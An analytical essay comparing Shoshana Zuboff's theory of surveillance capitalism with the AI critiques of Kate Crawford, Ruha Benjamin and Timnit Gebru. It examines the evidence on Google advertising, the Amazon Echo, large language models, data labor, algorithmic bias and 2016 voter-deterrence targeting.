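# Shoshana Zuboff and the AI ethics critics: Kate Crawford, Ruha Benjamin and Timnit Gebru compared

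## The four writers and the ground they share

Shoshana Zuboff is an American social theorist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economic order in which companies treat human experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behavior. Her subject is capitalism, and she discusses artificial intelligence as the technology companies use to turn data into predictions.

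Over the same years, other critics focused on AI itself. Kate Crawford, an Australian scholar of the politics of technology, published *Atlas of AI* in 2021. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, published *Race After Technology* in 2019. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, became known for her research on bias in AI systems. In 2021, a year after her disputed departure from Google, she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Readers often group all four as critics of "Big Tech", and they do agree on many points. They disagree about what companies take, whom they take it from, and what should be done in response.

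### Zuboff's mechanism

Zuboff traces surveillance capitalism to a crisis at Google around 2001. Her article *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, published the same year as the book, sets out the sequence. Google logged what people did on its search engine from the start, but at first it treated the logs as waste and stored them carelessly. Then it realized it could use them to improve search results. Zuboff calls this stage the behavioral value reinvestment cycle. All the value produced by people's behavior went back to them as better search, so Google had nothing left over to sell.

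The dot-com crash then brought pressure from investors. Advertisers had previously chosen the search pages where their ads appeared. Google now did the matching itself, using its logs to estimate which ads would interest which users. This used data beyond what Google needed to improve its search engine, and Zuboff calls the excess behavioral surplus. Google soon sought more of it. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, quotes a 2003 Google patent application that describes inferring details of a user's profile even when the user had withheld them for privacy reasons.

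Google used the surplus to make forecasts, which Zuboff calls prediction products. The first to succeed worldwide was the click-through rate, the probability that a user will click on an ad. If advertisers pay by the click, each showing of an ad earns, on average, the price of a click times the probability of a click. An ad priced at $1 per click with a 1 percent chance of being clicked brings in one cent, while an ad priced at 50 cents with a 4 percent chance brings in two. Whoever estimates the probabilities better therefore earns more from the same page. The buyers are advertisers and, later, other businesses and political campaigns with an interest in what people will do next. Users take no part in the sale. Zuboff rejects the popular saying that the user is the product, because in her account the product is the forecast and users are the source of its raw material.

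Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, and Zuboff attributes the increase to surplus behavioral data. The timing fits, but the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the data rather than other causes. Search itself was growing fast, and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, described the breakthrough as discovering that Google was in the auction business.

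Competition then pushes firms to collect data at scale, because more data improve their predictions. Variety improves them further, so firms extend collection from the screen into homes, cars and streets, and to more personal details such as voice, gait and mood. Eventually, Zuboff argues, firms learn that the surest way to predict behavior is to cause it. Her examples include a phone that shows a "buy" button as a runner's endorphins rise, a car engine that shuts down when an insurance payment is late, and *Pokémon Go*, an augmented-reality game that steered players toward restaurants and shops that had paid for the traffic.

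This step matters most to her theory, and the evidence for it is the weakest. Some of it comes from people in the industry, who have reasons to overstate the influence they sell. A drugstore chain's chief data scientist, for example, told her that technology could make people do something they otherwise would not have done, even if only five percent of them. Zuboff also cites Facebook's experiment on "emotional contagion", in which researchers altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users without telling them. The share of positive words in those users' own posts changed by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. An effect that small is weak evidence that a company can control people's moods, though the experiment is good evidence that a company will intervene in them without asking.

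Zuboff calls the resulting power "instrumentarian power," which works by knowing and shaping behavior through digital systems, without force. She combines two ideas in the term: "instrumentation," the network of sensors and computers that records behavior and acts on it, and "instrumentalization," the use of people as means to someone else's commercial ends. She objects to the common comparison with Orwell's Big Brother because a totalitarian state uses violence and wants to possess its subjects' souls, whereas an instrumentarian firm does not care what people believe or why they act, so long as their behavior yields data and revenue, an attitude she calls "radical indifference."

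In the 2022 paper, Zuboff extends the theory from firms to a whole institutional order, which she divides into four stages: the sale of human behavior, the concentration of knowledge, the remote steering of behavior, and dominance over governments themselves. At each stage, companies take over a function of public government and cause a new social harm. The harm she assigns to the second stage is epistemic inequality, the gap between what a person can know and what others can know about that person. Lawmakers treat disinformation, lost privacy and control over AI as separate problems, each with its own specialists, but Zuboff argues that all of them result from the original taking of data and will end only if it does. Racism and exploitative labor are much older than Google, so she would need to explain how they fit a theory with a single cause.

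### Materials, race and bias

Crawford starts from physical things such as mines, warehouses and data centers. In *Atlas of AI*, she argues that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. It is a material industry made of minerals, energy, human labor and enormous collections of data, and its systems can do little without people who label the data and choose the categories. Only large companies and states have the capital to assemble all this, and they build what serves them. Crawford therefore treats AI as both an instrument of power and a record of who holds it. Zuboff uses "extraction" chiefly for the taking of behavioral data, while Crawford also applies it to lithium and working hours. Her chapters move from the earth through labor, data, classification and emotion recognition to the state, so taking data is one part of a larger process.

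Benjamin (2019), in *Race After Technology*, starts from racial inequality in the United States and asks how new technology affects it. She uses the term "New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce existing inequities but that their makers promote, and the public sees, as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of an earlier era. The term adapts the title of Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow*, which describes how the American prison system created a racial caste under officially colorblind rules. It covers designs that openly amplify hierarchies, a larger number that copy social divisions by ignoring them, and some that are meant to fix racial bias but make it worse. Few of her cases depend on a programmer being racist. In one, computer scientists at Princeton tested a popular algorithm trained on human writing from the web and found that it associated White-sounding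 names with pleasant words and Black-sounding names with unpleasant ones.

Another of Benjamin's cases concerns Google's advertising business, where Zuboff locates the origin of surveillance capitalism. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google and got results suggesting that she had a criminal record. She then found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up ads hinting at arrests far more often than searches for White-sounding names did. Benjamin quotes the explanation that Google's system had learned from the clicks of prejudiced users and fed their preferences back to everyone else. Sweeney's study raised this as one possibility but did not establish the cause. If the explanation is right, the system worked as Zuboff describes, predicting clicks regardless of the ads' content. Zuboff's theory accounts for the mechanism and the profit motive. It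 explains much less about why the harm fell on people with Black-sounding names, which requires the history that Benjamin supplies.

Sweeney's test belongs to what is now called AI fairness research, the field in which Gebru made her reputation. Researchers in this field study algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how well a system works for different groups or how favorably it treats them. For a tool that flags people likely to commit another crime, a researcher might compare the share of each group that is flagged, the share of flagged people in each group who do reoffend, or each group's false positive rate, which is the share of people who would not reoffend that the tool still flags.

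These measures can conflict. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in group A reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. In both groups, the tool flags 80 percent of the people who reoffend, and 80 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. It will then wrongly flag 100 of the 500 people in group A who don't reoffend (20 percent), but only 40 of the 800 in group B (5 percent). The tool is equally accurate for both groups by the first two measures, but its rate of wrongly flagging people is four times higher in group A. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable, outside special cases, whenever the underlying rates differ between groups. Somebody has to decide which error matters more, and that decision can't be made by mathematics alone. The underlying rates are also uncertain, since they usually come from arrest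 records, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

Difficulties like these pushed part of the field from correcting bias toward criticizing power. Earlier work tended to treat bias as a defect that engineers could repair with more balanced data or adjusted thresholds. Some of Gebru's best-known research is close to that tradition. She and Joy Buolamwini measured the errors of commercial face-analysis products in the Gender Shades study, and with other colleagues she proposed "datasheets" that would record how a dataset was made and whether the people in it had consented. But making a face recognition system work equally well on everyone also makes it more useful to whoever owns the cameras. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Pratyusha Kalluri urged fellow researchers to ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is fair. Gebru set up DAIR to do research outside the large technology companies,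 with communities that AI systems affect. Many fairness researchers still work on measuring and correcting bias, and the critics of power still need their measurements.

### What they agree on

All four hold that companies and governments take data without meaningful consent. Zuboff gives the example of Google's Nest thermostat. Two University of London scholars calculated that a buyer who entered its network of connected devices and apps would need to review nearly a thousand contracts. An owner who refused the terms could lose the updates that keep the device safe. Stricter law has reduced the problem but not ended it. Zuboff cites a 2022 finding by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that online advertising exposes the average American's activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times.

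Crawford's central example is a collection of police mug shots that an American government agency shared with researchers to test face recognition. Benjamin describes California's gang database, in which 87 percent of the people listed were Black or Latinx and some were less than a year old. People cannot refuse a mug shot or a listing in a gang database the way they can refuse to buy a thermostat. Zuboff's remedy, giving people back the right to decide what they disclose, therefore fits the customer's situation more easily than the suspect's.

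They also agree that a handful of firms hold too much power. Zuboff names Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, and argues that their control of information is turning into control of society. Crawford arrives at a similar list by looking at computing infrastructure, which few other companies can afford to build. Gebru is also concerned about research, because the same companies employ or fund so many of the people who might criticize them. Benjamin pays less attention to market share and argues that private companies' choices amount to public policy made by people nobody elected.

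None of them trusts those companies to police themselves. Benjamin cites a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs in which a majority favored higher taxes on the rich and social benefits for the poor, but most of them also firmly opposed labor unions and government regulation. This suggests that people with good intentions can still resist outside control. Crawford complains that corporate codes of AI ethics rarely include any means of enforcement. Facebook created its Oversight Board in 2020 to rule on disputed content, and Zuboff describes it as a private body meant to protect the principle of self-regulation.

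Finally, they reject the idea that technology had to develop as it did. When Schmidt explained in 2009 that search engines "do retain this information for some time", he made a business decision sound like a property of search engines. Zuboff replies that it is surveillance capitalism, not search engines, that retains data. Her own language can make events sound just as inevitable, with its "laws of motion" and firms "compelled" by economic imperatives. Her two positions are consistent if firms are compelled only within the economic order and legislatures remain free to end it. Benjamin insists that people create their shared reality, though few have had a real say in it. DAIR declares in its statement of purpose that AI is not inevitable and its harms are preventable, and Crawford ends her book by defending the refusal of systems that concentrate power.

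### How far they have engaged with one another

The four writers have much in common but have rarely engaged with each other in print. The reference list of Zuboff's 2022 paper runs to about twenty pages and includes no work by Crawford, Ruha Benjamin or Gebru. It also omits Buolamwini and Simone Browne, a scholar of surveillance and Blackness who has appeared in conversation with Zuboff. Zuboff is aware of their themes, since she cites Abeba Birhane's article on the algorithmic colonization of Africa, the journalist Karen Hao's reporting on AI and colonialism, and a *Time* investigation of the working conditions of Facebook's content moderators in Africa. One bibliography cannot show everything an author has read, but the omissions are notable in a long paper that treats control over AI as a central danger.

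The other three have not answered her at length either. *Race After Technology* came out months after *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, too soon to be a reply, and Benjamin builds her argument on Alexander and on Khalil Muhammad's history of racial statistics. Crawford bases her book, published two years later, on supply chains and the history of classification.

Zuboff and Benjamin have been allies in at least one campaign. In September 2020 both were among the 25 members of the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of critics that the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr helped to launch before the American presidential election. Facebook's official board had not yet begun hearing cases. Joining the group did not require them to agree on what was wrong with Facebook. The comparison between Zuboff and the AI ethics critics comes largely from readers.

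## What is taken and who does the work: the Amazon Echo and large language models

The Amazon Echo is a small speaker that answers spoken requests through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Zuboff traces how the record of a command, such as a request to turn on the hall lights, enters the advertising market, while Crawford traces the device itself back to the mining of its raw materials.

### One command to an Echo

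In *A Fundamentally Illegitimate Choice*, a 2019 interview with The Intercept, Zuboff described Alexa and every other "smart" product as "supply chain interfaces" that carry raw material for prediction products. Amazon needs to hear a user's command in order to turn on the lights. If it also uses the command to work out what the user might buy, the record of that command becomes behavioral surplus.

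Her 2022 paper cites an experiment that tested whether Amazon does this. In *Your Echos are Heard*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022) set up Echo speakers for nine fictional customers, each with a separate Amazon account and a single interest, such as fashion, pets or dating. For each customer they installed 50 popular voice apps on that subject, 450 in all, and had a computer speak commands to them. A control Echo had no apps. The researchers then visited the same websites from every account at the same time and recorded how much advertisers bid to show each customer an ad. They used bids because outsiders can't see what happens on Amazon's servers. Advertisers tend to bid more when they know something about a person, so a difference in bids suggests that information about the customer has reached them.

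Installing the apps made no visible difference to the bids. Once the customers had "talked" to the apps, six of the nine drew significantly higher bids than the control, and the median bid for the pet lover was about five times the control's. The paper also reports bids up to 30 times higher, but that figure compares the highest bids for one customer, the health enthusiast, with the control's average, and the health enthusiast was one of the three whose bids did not differ significantly overall. The researchers also asked Amazon for the data it held on each account, and found that it had listed fashion and beauty products as interests for the fashion customer. Forty-one outside companies matched their tracking cookies with Amazon's, and those companies did the same with 247 others. After the researchers released their first draft, Amazon changed its Alexa help pages to disclose that it uses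 interactions with Alexa to target ads.

This is good evidence that what people say to a speaker at home affects the ads they see elsewhere, but it does not show that Amazon mined the recordings themselves. The final version of the paper concludes only that Amazon uses at least the metadata, such as which apps a person talks to. The experiment also did not test whether the ads changed anyone's behavior.

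The hall lights example also shows a problem with the word "surplus". Rob Lucas points out in *The Surveillance Business*, an essay on Zuboff's career, that data are not used up when someone uses them. The same record can operate the lamp, improve Alexa's hearing and inform an ad, so it can't be divided into a part the service needs and a part that is surplus. Citing the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, Lucas adds that data are hard to describe as stolen, because copying them leaves the original in place. Zuboff can answer that the wrong is using the record for a purpose the speaker never agreed to. That answer preserves her complaint against Amazon, but it defines surplus by what the speaker permitted rather than as a quantity that a company accumulates.

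*Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), a large diagram with an essay by Crawford and the Serbian scholar and artist Vladan Joler, starts from the same request, taken from an Amazon promotional video. It follows an Echo from mining to disposal and counts three things taken along the way: materials, labor and data. The supply chain it describes is physical, made up of ships and smelters. The electronics industry uses rare earth elements in speakers and many other components. At the Chinese mines described in the essay, only 0.2 percent of the clay contains these elements, and refining one ton produces 75,000 liters of acidic water and a ton of radioactive residue. Tin for solder comes partly from the Indonesian island of Bangka, where informal miners dive to the seabed for it. Crawford and Joler compare the dollar a day that Amnesty International found cobalt miners earning in the Congo with the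 $275 million a day that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, gained in early 2018.

The command travels to a data center. Crawford and Joler could not say how much energy it uses there, because Amazon did not publish the figures. Parsons (2021) recounts in *Mining More Than Data* that a discarded Echo may go to a waste dump in Ghana or Pakistan.

Much of this evidence concerns electronics in general. An Echo plugs into the wall, so the essay's passage on Bolivian lithium applies mainly to an optional battery base. Ordinary radios also contain tin. Crawford and Joler do not estimate what share of any harm comes from one speaker. More specific evidence comes from the advocacy group China Labor Watch, which reported in 2018 on a Foxconn factory in Hengyang that made Echos. It found that agency workers, who have less security than regular staff, made up more than 40 percent of the workforce,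 although Chinese law limits them to 10 percent.

The labor specific to AI comes after the Echo is sold. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Amazon used thousands of people, in countries including Costa Rica, India and Romania, to listen to Alexa recordings and correct the software's interpretation of them. Some reviewed as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. Crawford and Joler argue that the Echo's owner also works for Amazon, because repeating or rewording a question tells the company that the first answer failed. They describe the user as a consumer, a resource, a worker and a product at once. Zuboff treats the user only as a source of raw material and leaves the workers who review recordings out of her account of Alexa.

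In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that let owners of some Echo models keep their recordings on the device. At the time, it was introducing Alexa+, a new version of the assistant built on large language models.

### What a language model takes

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. Zuboff told *El País* in December 2025 that AI is a further stage of surveillance capitalism, "still based on theft". The best-known criticism from the AI ethics side, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), came out before ChatGPT. Gebru wrote it with the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and with Margaret Mitchell, her co-lead on Google's Ethical AI team.

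"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," which Gebru co-wrote, asks whether language models can be too big and examines whose words they learn from. OpenAI, for example, built the training set for its early model GPT-2 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that about two thirds of American Reddit users were men and a similar share were under 30. Filters can narrow the range of writers further. One large collection of web text left out any page containing a word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex, and so lost pages on which gay and transgender people discuss their own lives. The paper warns that developers who collect more text than they can document will not know what their models have learned.

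A developer could answer either Zuboff's objection or this one without answering the other. If the wrong is theft, a developer could put it right by asking permission and paying, but a model trained entirely on licensed text could still reproduce the views of young American men as if they were everyone's. A developer could also assemble a carefully balanced collection without asking any author's permission.

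The paper's other main argument is about environmental harm. It cites an estimate that developing one language model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tons a year. The estimate was much too high; Google researchers later calculated that the search had emitted about one eighty-eighth as much. But the paper's question of who is harmed and who benefits doesn't depend on that figure. Its example is the Maldives, which rising seas threaten and whose language, Dhivehi, had no comparable model. Crawford made a similar case about newer systems in *Nature* in 2024. She reported that in July 2022, the month before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the Iowa data centers it was using took about 6 percent of the local district's water. She called for laws requiring companies to disclose their systems'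 environmental effects.

The title phrase "stochastic parrot" has aged less well than the paper's arguments about data and cost, which stand without it. It describes a system that stitches words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning, and models have since become far more capable than that description suggests. Gebru still holds that scale is the wrong goal. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that engineers should build tools for defined tasks instead.

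By the time the paper appeared, two of its authors no longer worked at Google. Both sides agree that in November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. They also agree that she set conditions, including that the company tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and that she offered to agree on a leaving date if it refused. Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, wrote that the authors had submitted the paper a day before their deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru says Google fired her, because she had proposed discussing a date after her vacation and a manager instead accepted, with immediate effect, a resignation she had never given. The manager also cited an email in which Gebru had told colleagues that the company's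 diversity efforts were pointless.

Dean had a point about efficiency, as the later correction to the carbon estimate suggests, but this was an ordinary reason to ask for revisions and a weak reason to order a withdrawal. Several Google researchers said the internal review normally checked for trade secrets, not for gaps in the literature. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologized that the episode had made some employees doubt their place at the company, but did not say that Google had fired Gebru. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

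The affair is close to a textbook case of what Zuboff describes in her 2022 paper, where she argues that the largest companies employ most AI scientists and so decide which questions anyone studies and which findings become public. Zuboff's argument leaves out the email. Gebru, one of the few Black women in a senior research post at Google, connected the treatment of her paper with the treatment of people like her.

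### Subscriptions, books and chat logs

In Zuboff's theory, companies take something without permission and sell predictions of behavior made from it. Language models fit the first part of this theory better than the second.

Developers trained their models on vast amounts of text without asking the people who wrote it. A federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could lawfully train on books but had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. A novel, though, is a finished work that its author wrote for others to read, and usually to sell. Much of the computer code that programmers have posted for reuse is also finished work written for others, though not for sale. The dispute over such work is about copyright and pay. Crawford's broader sense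 of extraction covers it more easily than Zuboff's behavioral surplus, which refers to traces people leave behind while using a service.

The second half fits worse. A language model predicts words, and a subscriber buys an essay or a working program. Nobody in that sale is paying to know what the subscriber will do next. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six leading American developers in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. That raises a serious question of consent, but it does not prove Zuboff right, because using chats to improve the chatbot resembles Google's early use of its search logs, which she treats as benign.

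Zuboff's theory is much more useful now that chatbot companies are turning to advertising. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see, except in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. The company said it would leave out sensitive subjects such as health and religion. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free version and its cheapest paid one, matching them to the subject of the conversation. It promised not to sell users' data to advertisers. Zuboff heard a similar promise from Google in 2012, and in the interview with The Intercept she explained that a company can keep it because the raw material is too valuable to sell. People tell a chatbot things they would never type into a search box, so predictions made from chats could be very accurate.

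But this is a choice of business model, and companies have chosen differently. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. Zuboff's claim is therefore accurate about some AI products and a forecast about others. As a description of AI in general, it stretches "surveillance capitalism" until the term means little more than taking data without consent. She may address this in her next book, still untitled, which Profile Books has listed for March 18, 2027. The publisher describes a struggle between surveillance capitalism and democracy and refers again to the sale of behavioral predictions, but does not mention AI.

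### Who does the work

Zuboff's first subject was labor. For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she spent years among workers at a handful of American companies that were bringing in computers. At pulp mills, operators who had judged the pulp by touch and smell now sat in control rooms reading numbers from a screen. She saw that the computers automated the work and also produced a continuous record of it, and she coined the verb "informate" for producing this record. Workers could use the record to understand the whole process and take on more responsibility, or managers could use it to watch them.

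By 2019, work had become marginal in Zuboff's analysis. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* adapts Marx's image of capital as a vampire that feeds on labor: "Instead of labor, surveillance capitalism feeds on every aspect of every human's experience."

Lucas thinks this gets the economics wrong. Google and Facebook earn nearly all their money from advertising, which is a cost to the companies that buy it. Those companies can pay only out of what they earn by making and selling things, so he argues that an industry that depends on their budgets cannot be the dominant form of capitalism. Even perfect prediction would not remove this limit, because customers have only so much to spend, and every sale Google guaranteed to one advertiser would leave less for the rest. In *Capitalism’s New Clothes* (2019), a long review for *The Baffler*, Morozov made the related complaint that Zuboff stresses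 surveillance at the expense of capitalism. He finds her reasoning circular because she says surveillance capitalism compels companies to collect data, and her evidence of the compulsion is that they collect it. *Putting the ‘Capitalism’ in ‘Surveillance Capitalism’*, a 2021 essay in *Current Affairs*, makes the same criticism of her emphasis and names people it obscures, including the workers who label data and moderate content.

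These are fair objections to the book, though Lucas's point about advertising applies less to AI companies that charge their users. Zuboff returns to labor in about half a page of the 2022 paper. She borrows from Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist who argued in the 1890s that the division of labor had become the basis of social order. In her view, the "division of learning", meaning who gets to know what, now has that role, and the division of labor falls under it. One sign of this, she says, is that companies use AI to cut labor costs and simplify jobs further than makes economic sense, a finding she takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. The other is a new "AI serfdom", in which poor gig workers across the global south train algorithms and moderate content for starvation wages.

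On this account, exploitation is an effect of unequal knowledge. That is partly right, since data workers often don't know which company will use their work, or for what. Kenyan workers at the outsourcing company Sama labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such material. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's contract with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, and that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Seeing the contract would have shown them how large the gap was, but they would still have needed a union or a better job to go to in order to close it.

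Crawford focuses on employers' control over workers. Her chapter on labor in *Atlas of AI* opens in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where workers must keep up with a rate that software sets and monitors. She traces the practice back through Frederick Taylor, who timed factory workers with a stopwatch, to the workshops that Charles Babbage studied in the 1830s. She argues that employers have always wanted to control workers' time and that AI lets them do it more precisely. She is more concerned that companies treat people like robots than that robots will replace them. Her argument resembles Zuboff's work from 1988.

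Gebru takes the same side in "The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence", a 2022 essay for *Noema* that she wrote with Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver, and the sociologist Milagros Miceli. They treat data labelers, content moderators, warehouse staff and drivers as one workforce, which the industry keeps scattered and out of sight. One example is Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi and lost his job after trying to organize his colleagues. The essay urges AI ethics researchers to support workers who organize across borders. Zuboff's remedy, ending the secret collection of behavioral data, would not have restored Motaung's job.

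Recent evidence also complicates the picture of data work as serfdom in the global south. In 2025 the Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The sample is small, and a union has reason to look for grievances, but these workers live in the same country as the companies that need them. Mercor, a firm that hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, said the same year that it paid its contractors an average of more than $85 an hour. These specialists may know no more than the Kenyan labelers did about what the developer will do with their answers, but they earn many times as much because they are hard to replace.

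## Race and bias: voter targeting, face recognition and a hospital algorithm

Critics who found workers missing from *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* often found race missing too. Zuboff writes about what companies take from "us". She compares Google's seizure of data to the Spanish conquest of the Americas and concludes that "we are the native peoples now". Gary Kafer, in *Surveillance capitalism and its racial discontents*, a 2019 review, asks whom that "we" includes. The Taíno, whom the Spaniards met first, lost their land and in most cases their lives, while a Google user loses control over some information. Kafer adds that Zuboff's comparison treats unlike experiences as equivalent, which is what she accuses Google of doing.

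Some of the history Zuboff leaves out was already in print. Simone Browne (2015), in *Dark Matters*, traced present-day surveillance to methods that slaveholders and colonial governments used to control Black people, such as branding and runaway notices. New York City's lantern laws required people of color to carry a light after dark and let White people police anyone who did not. Kwet, in *The Golden Age of Racial Surveillance*, adds an example closer to Zuboff's subject. Well over a century before Google, slaveholders recorded what enslaved farm workers did and analyzed the records to predict and change their routines. But these slaveholders sold crops rather than forecasts and enforced their plans with violence, so Zuboff can still say that the trade in predictions is new.

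Browne and Zuboff met in September 2020, when the writer Naomi Klein hosted *Surveillance in an Era of Pandemic and Protest*, an online conversation organized by Rutgers University and The Intercept. Browne said that "surveillance is nothing new to Black folks". Zuboff focused on what might come next, arguing that the pandemic need not end in "comprehensive biosurveillance of all of society". In her 2022 paper, she discusses race more but still focuses on the future. She warns that if communities of color and activists can become targets today, anyone can become one tomorrow.

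Later scholars have tried to join the two accounts. Many draw on Cedric Robinson's *Black Marxism* (1983), which used the term racial capitalism for his argument that capitalism grew by dividing people into races and profiting from the division. Chaz Arnett's *Data: the New Cotton* (2022) criticizes much of the work on surveillance capitalism for never examining how race operates within it. One of Arnett's examples is voice-recognition companies that used prisoners' phone calls to develop and test their products. American prisons hold a disproportionate number of Black people, and prisoners can't choose another phone service. Arnett's theory adds an explanation of why companies get the recordings from prisoners to Zuboff's account of why they want them.

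The comparison with cotton fits Google and Facebook less well. Advertisers pay most to reach people with money to spend, so neither company depends on Black users as the cotton trade depended on enslaved workers. Jooste (2021), in *Surveillance capitalism as white world-making*, goes further than Arnett, arguing that surveillance capitalism can flourish only within a colonial way of thinking. That claim is hard to reconcile with the large advertising businesses that Chinese companies have built on the same kind of data. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that race affects who gets watched and what happens to them afterward.

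### The 2016 "deterrence" audience

Zuboff discusses race most fully in the 2022 paper, in her account of Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. She relies on the British broadcaster Channel 4 News, which in 2020 obtained a campaign database covering almost 200 million American voters. Some of the data came from Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had acquired Facebook data illicitly. The campaign had sorted voters in 16 states into audiences and labeled one of them "Deterrence". Channel 4 News' *Explained*, a video about the investigation, reports that the campaign wanted these voters to stay home and that 3.5 million of them were Black Americans. In Wisconsin, Black voters made up 5.4 percent of the population but 17 percent of the deterrence audience.

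The campaign disputed the story. Its digital director, Brad Parscale, had told PBS he was "nearly 100 percent sure" it ran nothing aimed at African Americans, as Ms. Magazine's *The Deterrence Project* (2020) reported. According to The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020), an aide who had handled the data said the campaign never used the material. These denials are hard to reconcile with what a campaign official told reporters before the election: "We have three major voter suppression operations underway."

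Nobody can settle the matter by looking at the ads, because Facebook had no public ad library in 2016 and many of the campaign's posts vanished once it stopped paying for them, according to The Next Web (2020). The same article reports that the campaign placed almost six million ads on Facebook in total. Zuboff gives nearly the same figure for the messages aimed at deterrence targets alone, which appears to be a mistake.

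Facebook's part in the episode illustrates what Zuboff means by radical indifference. She traces the idea to Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon wanted machines to transmit signals accurately, and for that purpose the meaning of a message, including whether it was true, did not matter. Zuboff argues that Facebook applied this principle to human conversation because doing so was profitable. False stories draw clicks as accurate ones do, so favoring accurate stories would only reduce the data it could collect. She quotes a memo in which the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth conceded that someone might die in a terrorist attack and still called connecting more people "*de facto* good". For such a system, she writes, targeting people to keep them from voting is equivalent to targeting them to sell a jacket.

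Indifference describes Facebook better than it describes the campaign, which cared a great deal about whom it reached. Other groups also took advantage of Facebook's indifference. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation that posed as a Black organization and bought a Facebook ad urging people not to vote. To reach Black users, the operation chose from Facebook's ready-made list of interests, which included Martin Luther King Jr. and Malcolm X.

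### Whether the targeting worked

Zuboff concludes that surveillance capitalism "tipped the scales for Trump". Part of her evidence is that between 2012 and 2016 Black turnout fell by 5.3 percentage points in swing states and by 4.3 points elsewhere. The figures come from *Why did Trump win?* (Fraga, McElwee and colleagues, 2017), which uses voting records and does not examine the ads.

Most of the decline, then, also happened in states where the campaign had little reason to discourage anyone. Barack Obama's absence from the ballot may have contributed. Only one point of the drop is particular to swing states, and the ads are just one possible cause of it. Another is the strict voter ID law that Wisconsin had begun enforcing. The results for individual states are also inconclusive. Black turnout fell by more than 12 points in Michigan and Wisconsin, both central to the campaign's plans,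 but by 4 points in Florida, less than the national average.

Channel 4 also looked at a mostly Black precinct in Milwaukee, where the campaign had marked 636 people for deterrence. Only 206 of them voted. This low turnout doesn't by itself show that the ads worked. If the campaign's model picked out Clinton supporters who seldom voted, most of them would have stayed home without seeing any ads. Turnout could be the same whether the campaign predicted these people's behavior or changed it, so Zuboff's claim about control needs evidence that the ads changed it.

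Experiments can measure the effect of ads by withholding them from people chosen at random. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) note that direct evidence on digital ads is scarce and that earlier trials of Facebook ads had found no statistically significant effect on turnout. In a much larger trial during the 2020 election, Minali Aggarwal, Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million campaign, made up largely of ads against Trump, that covered two million voters in five swing states. On average the ads did not change turnout, but they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Joe Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump.

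The second effect is the closer parallel to deterrence, because those ads discouraged a candidate's likely supporters. If the 2016 ads had worked equally well on all 3.5 million Black voters the campaign marked, they would have kept about 10,500 people home across 16 states. Trump won Wisconsin alone by about 23,000 votes. Ads written to deter people might work better, but they would have had to work several times better to decide the election.

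The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues gives Zuboff more support. More than 10,000 Americans let the researchers record the ads they saw online in the six weeks before the 2016 election, and the researchers then checked official records to see who had voted. People who had seen ads discouraging voting were about 1.9 percentage points less likely to vote than similar people who had not. The ads went disproportionately to non-White residents of mostly non-White counties in swing states. But the study counted only ads from sponsors that had filed no reports with the federal authorities, so it does not cover the Trump campaign's own ads. It was also not an experiment. The researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics, but Facebook chose audiences using far more information, some of which probably predicts who will vote. In a summary for the press, Kim and colleagues equate the effect with 4.7 million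 lost votes. That is 1.9 percent of the entire voting-age population, so the figure holds only if most of that population saw the ads.

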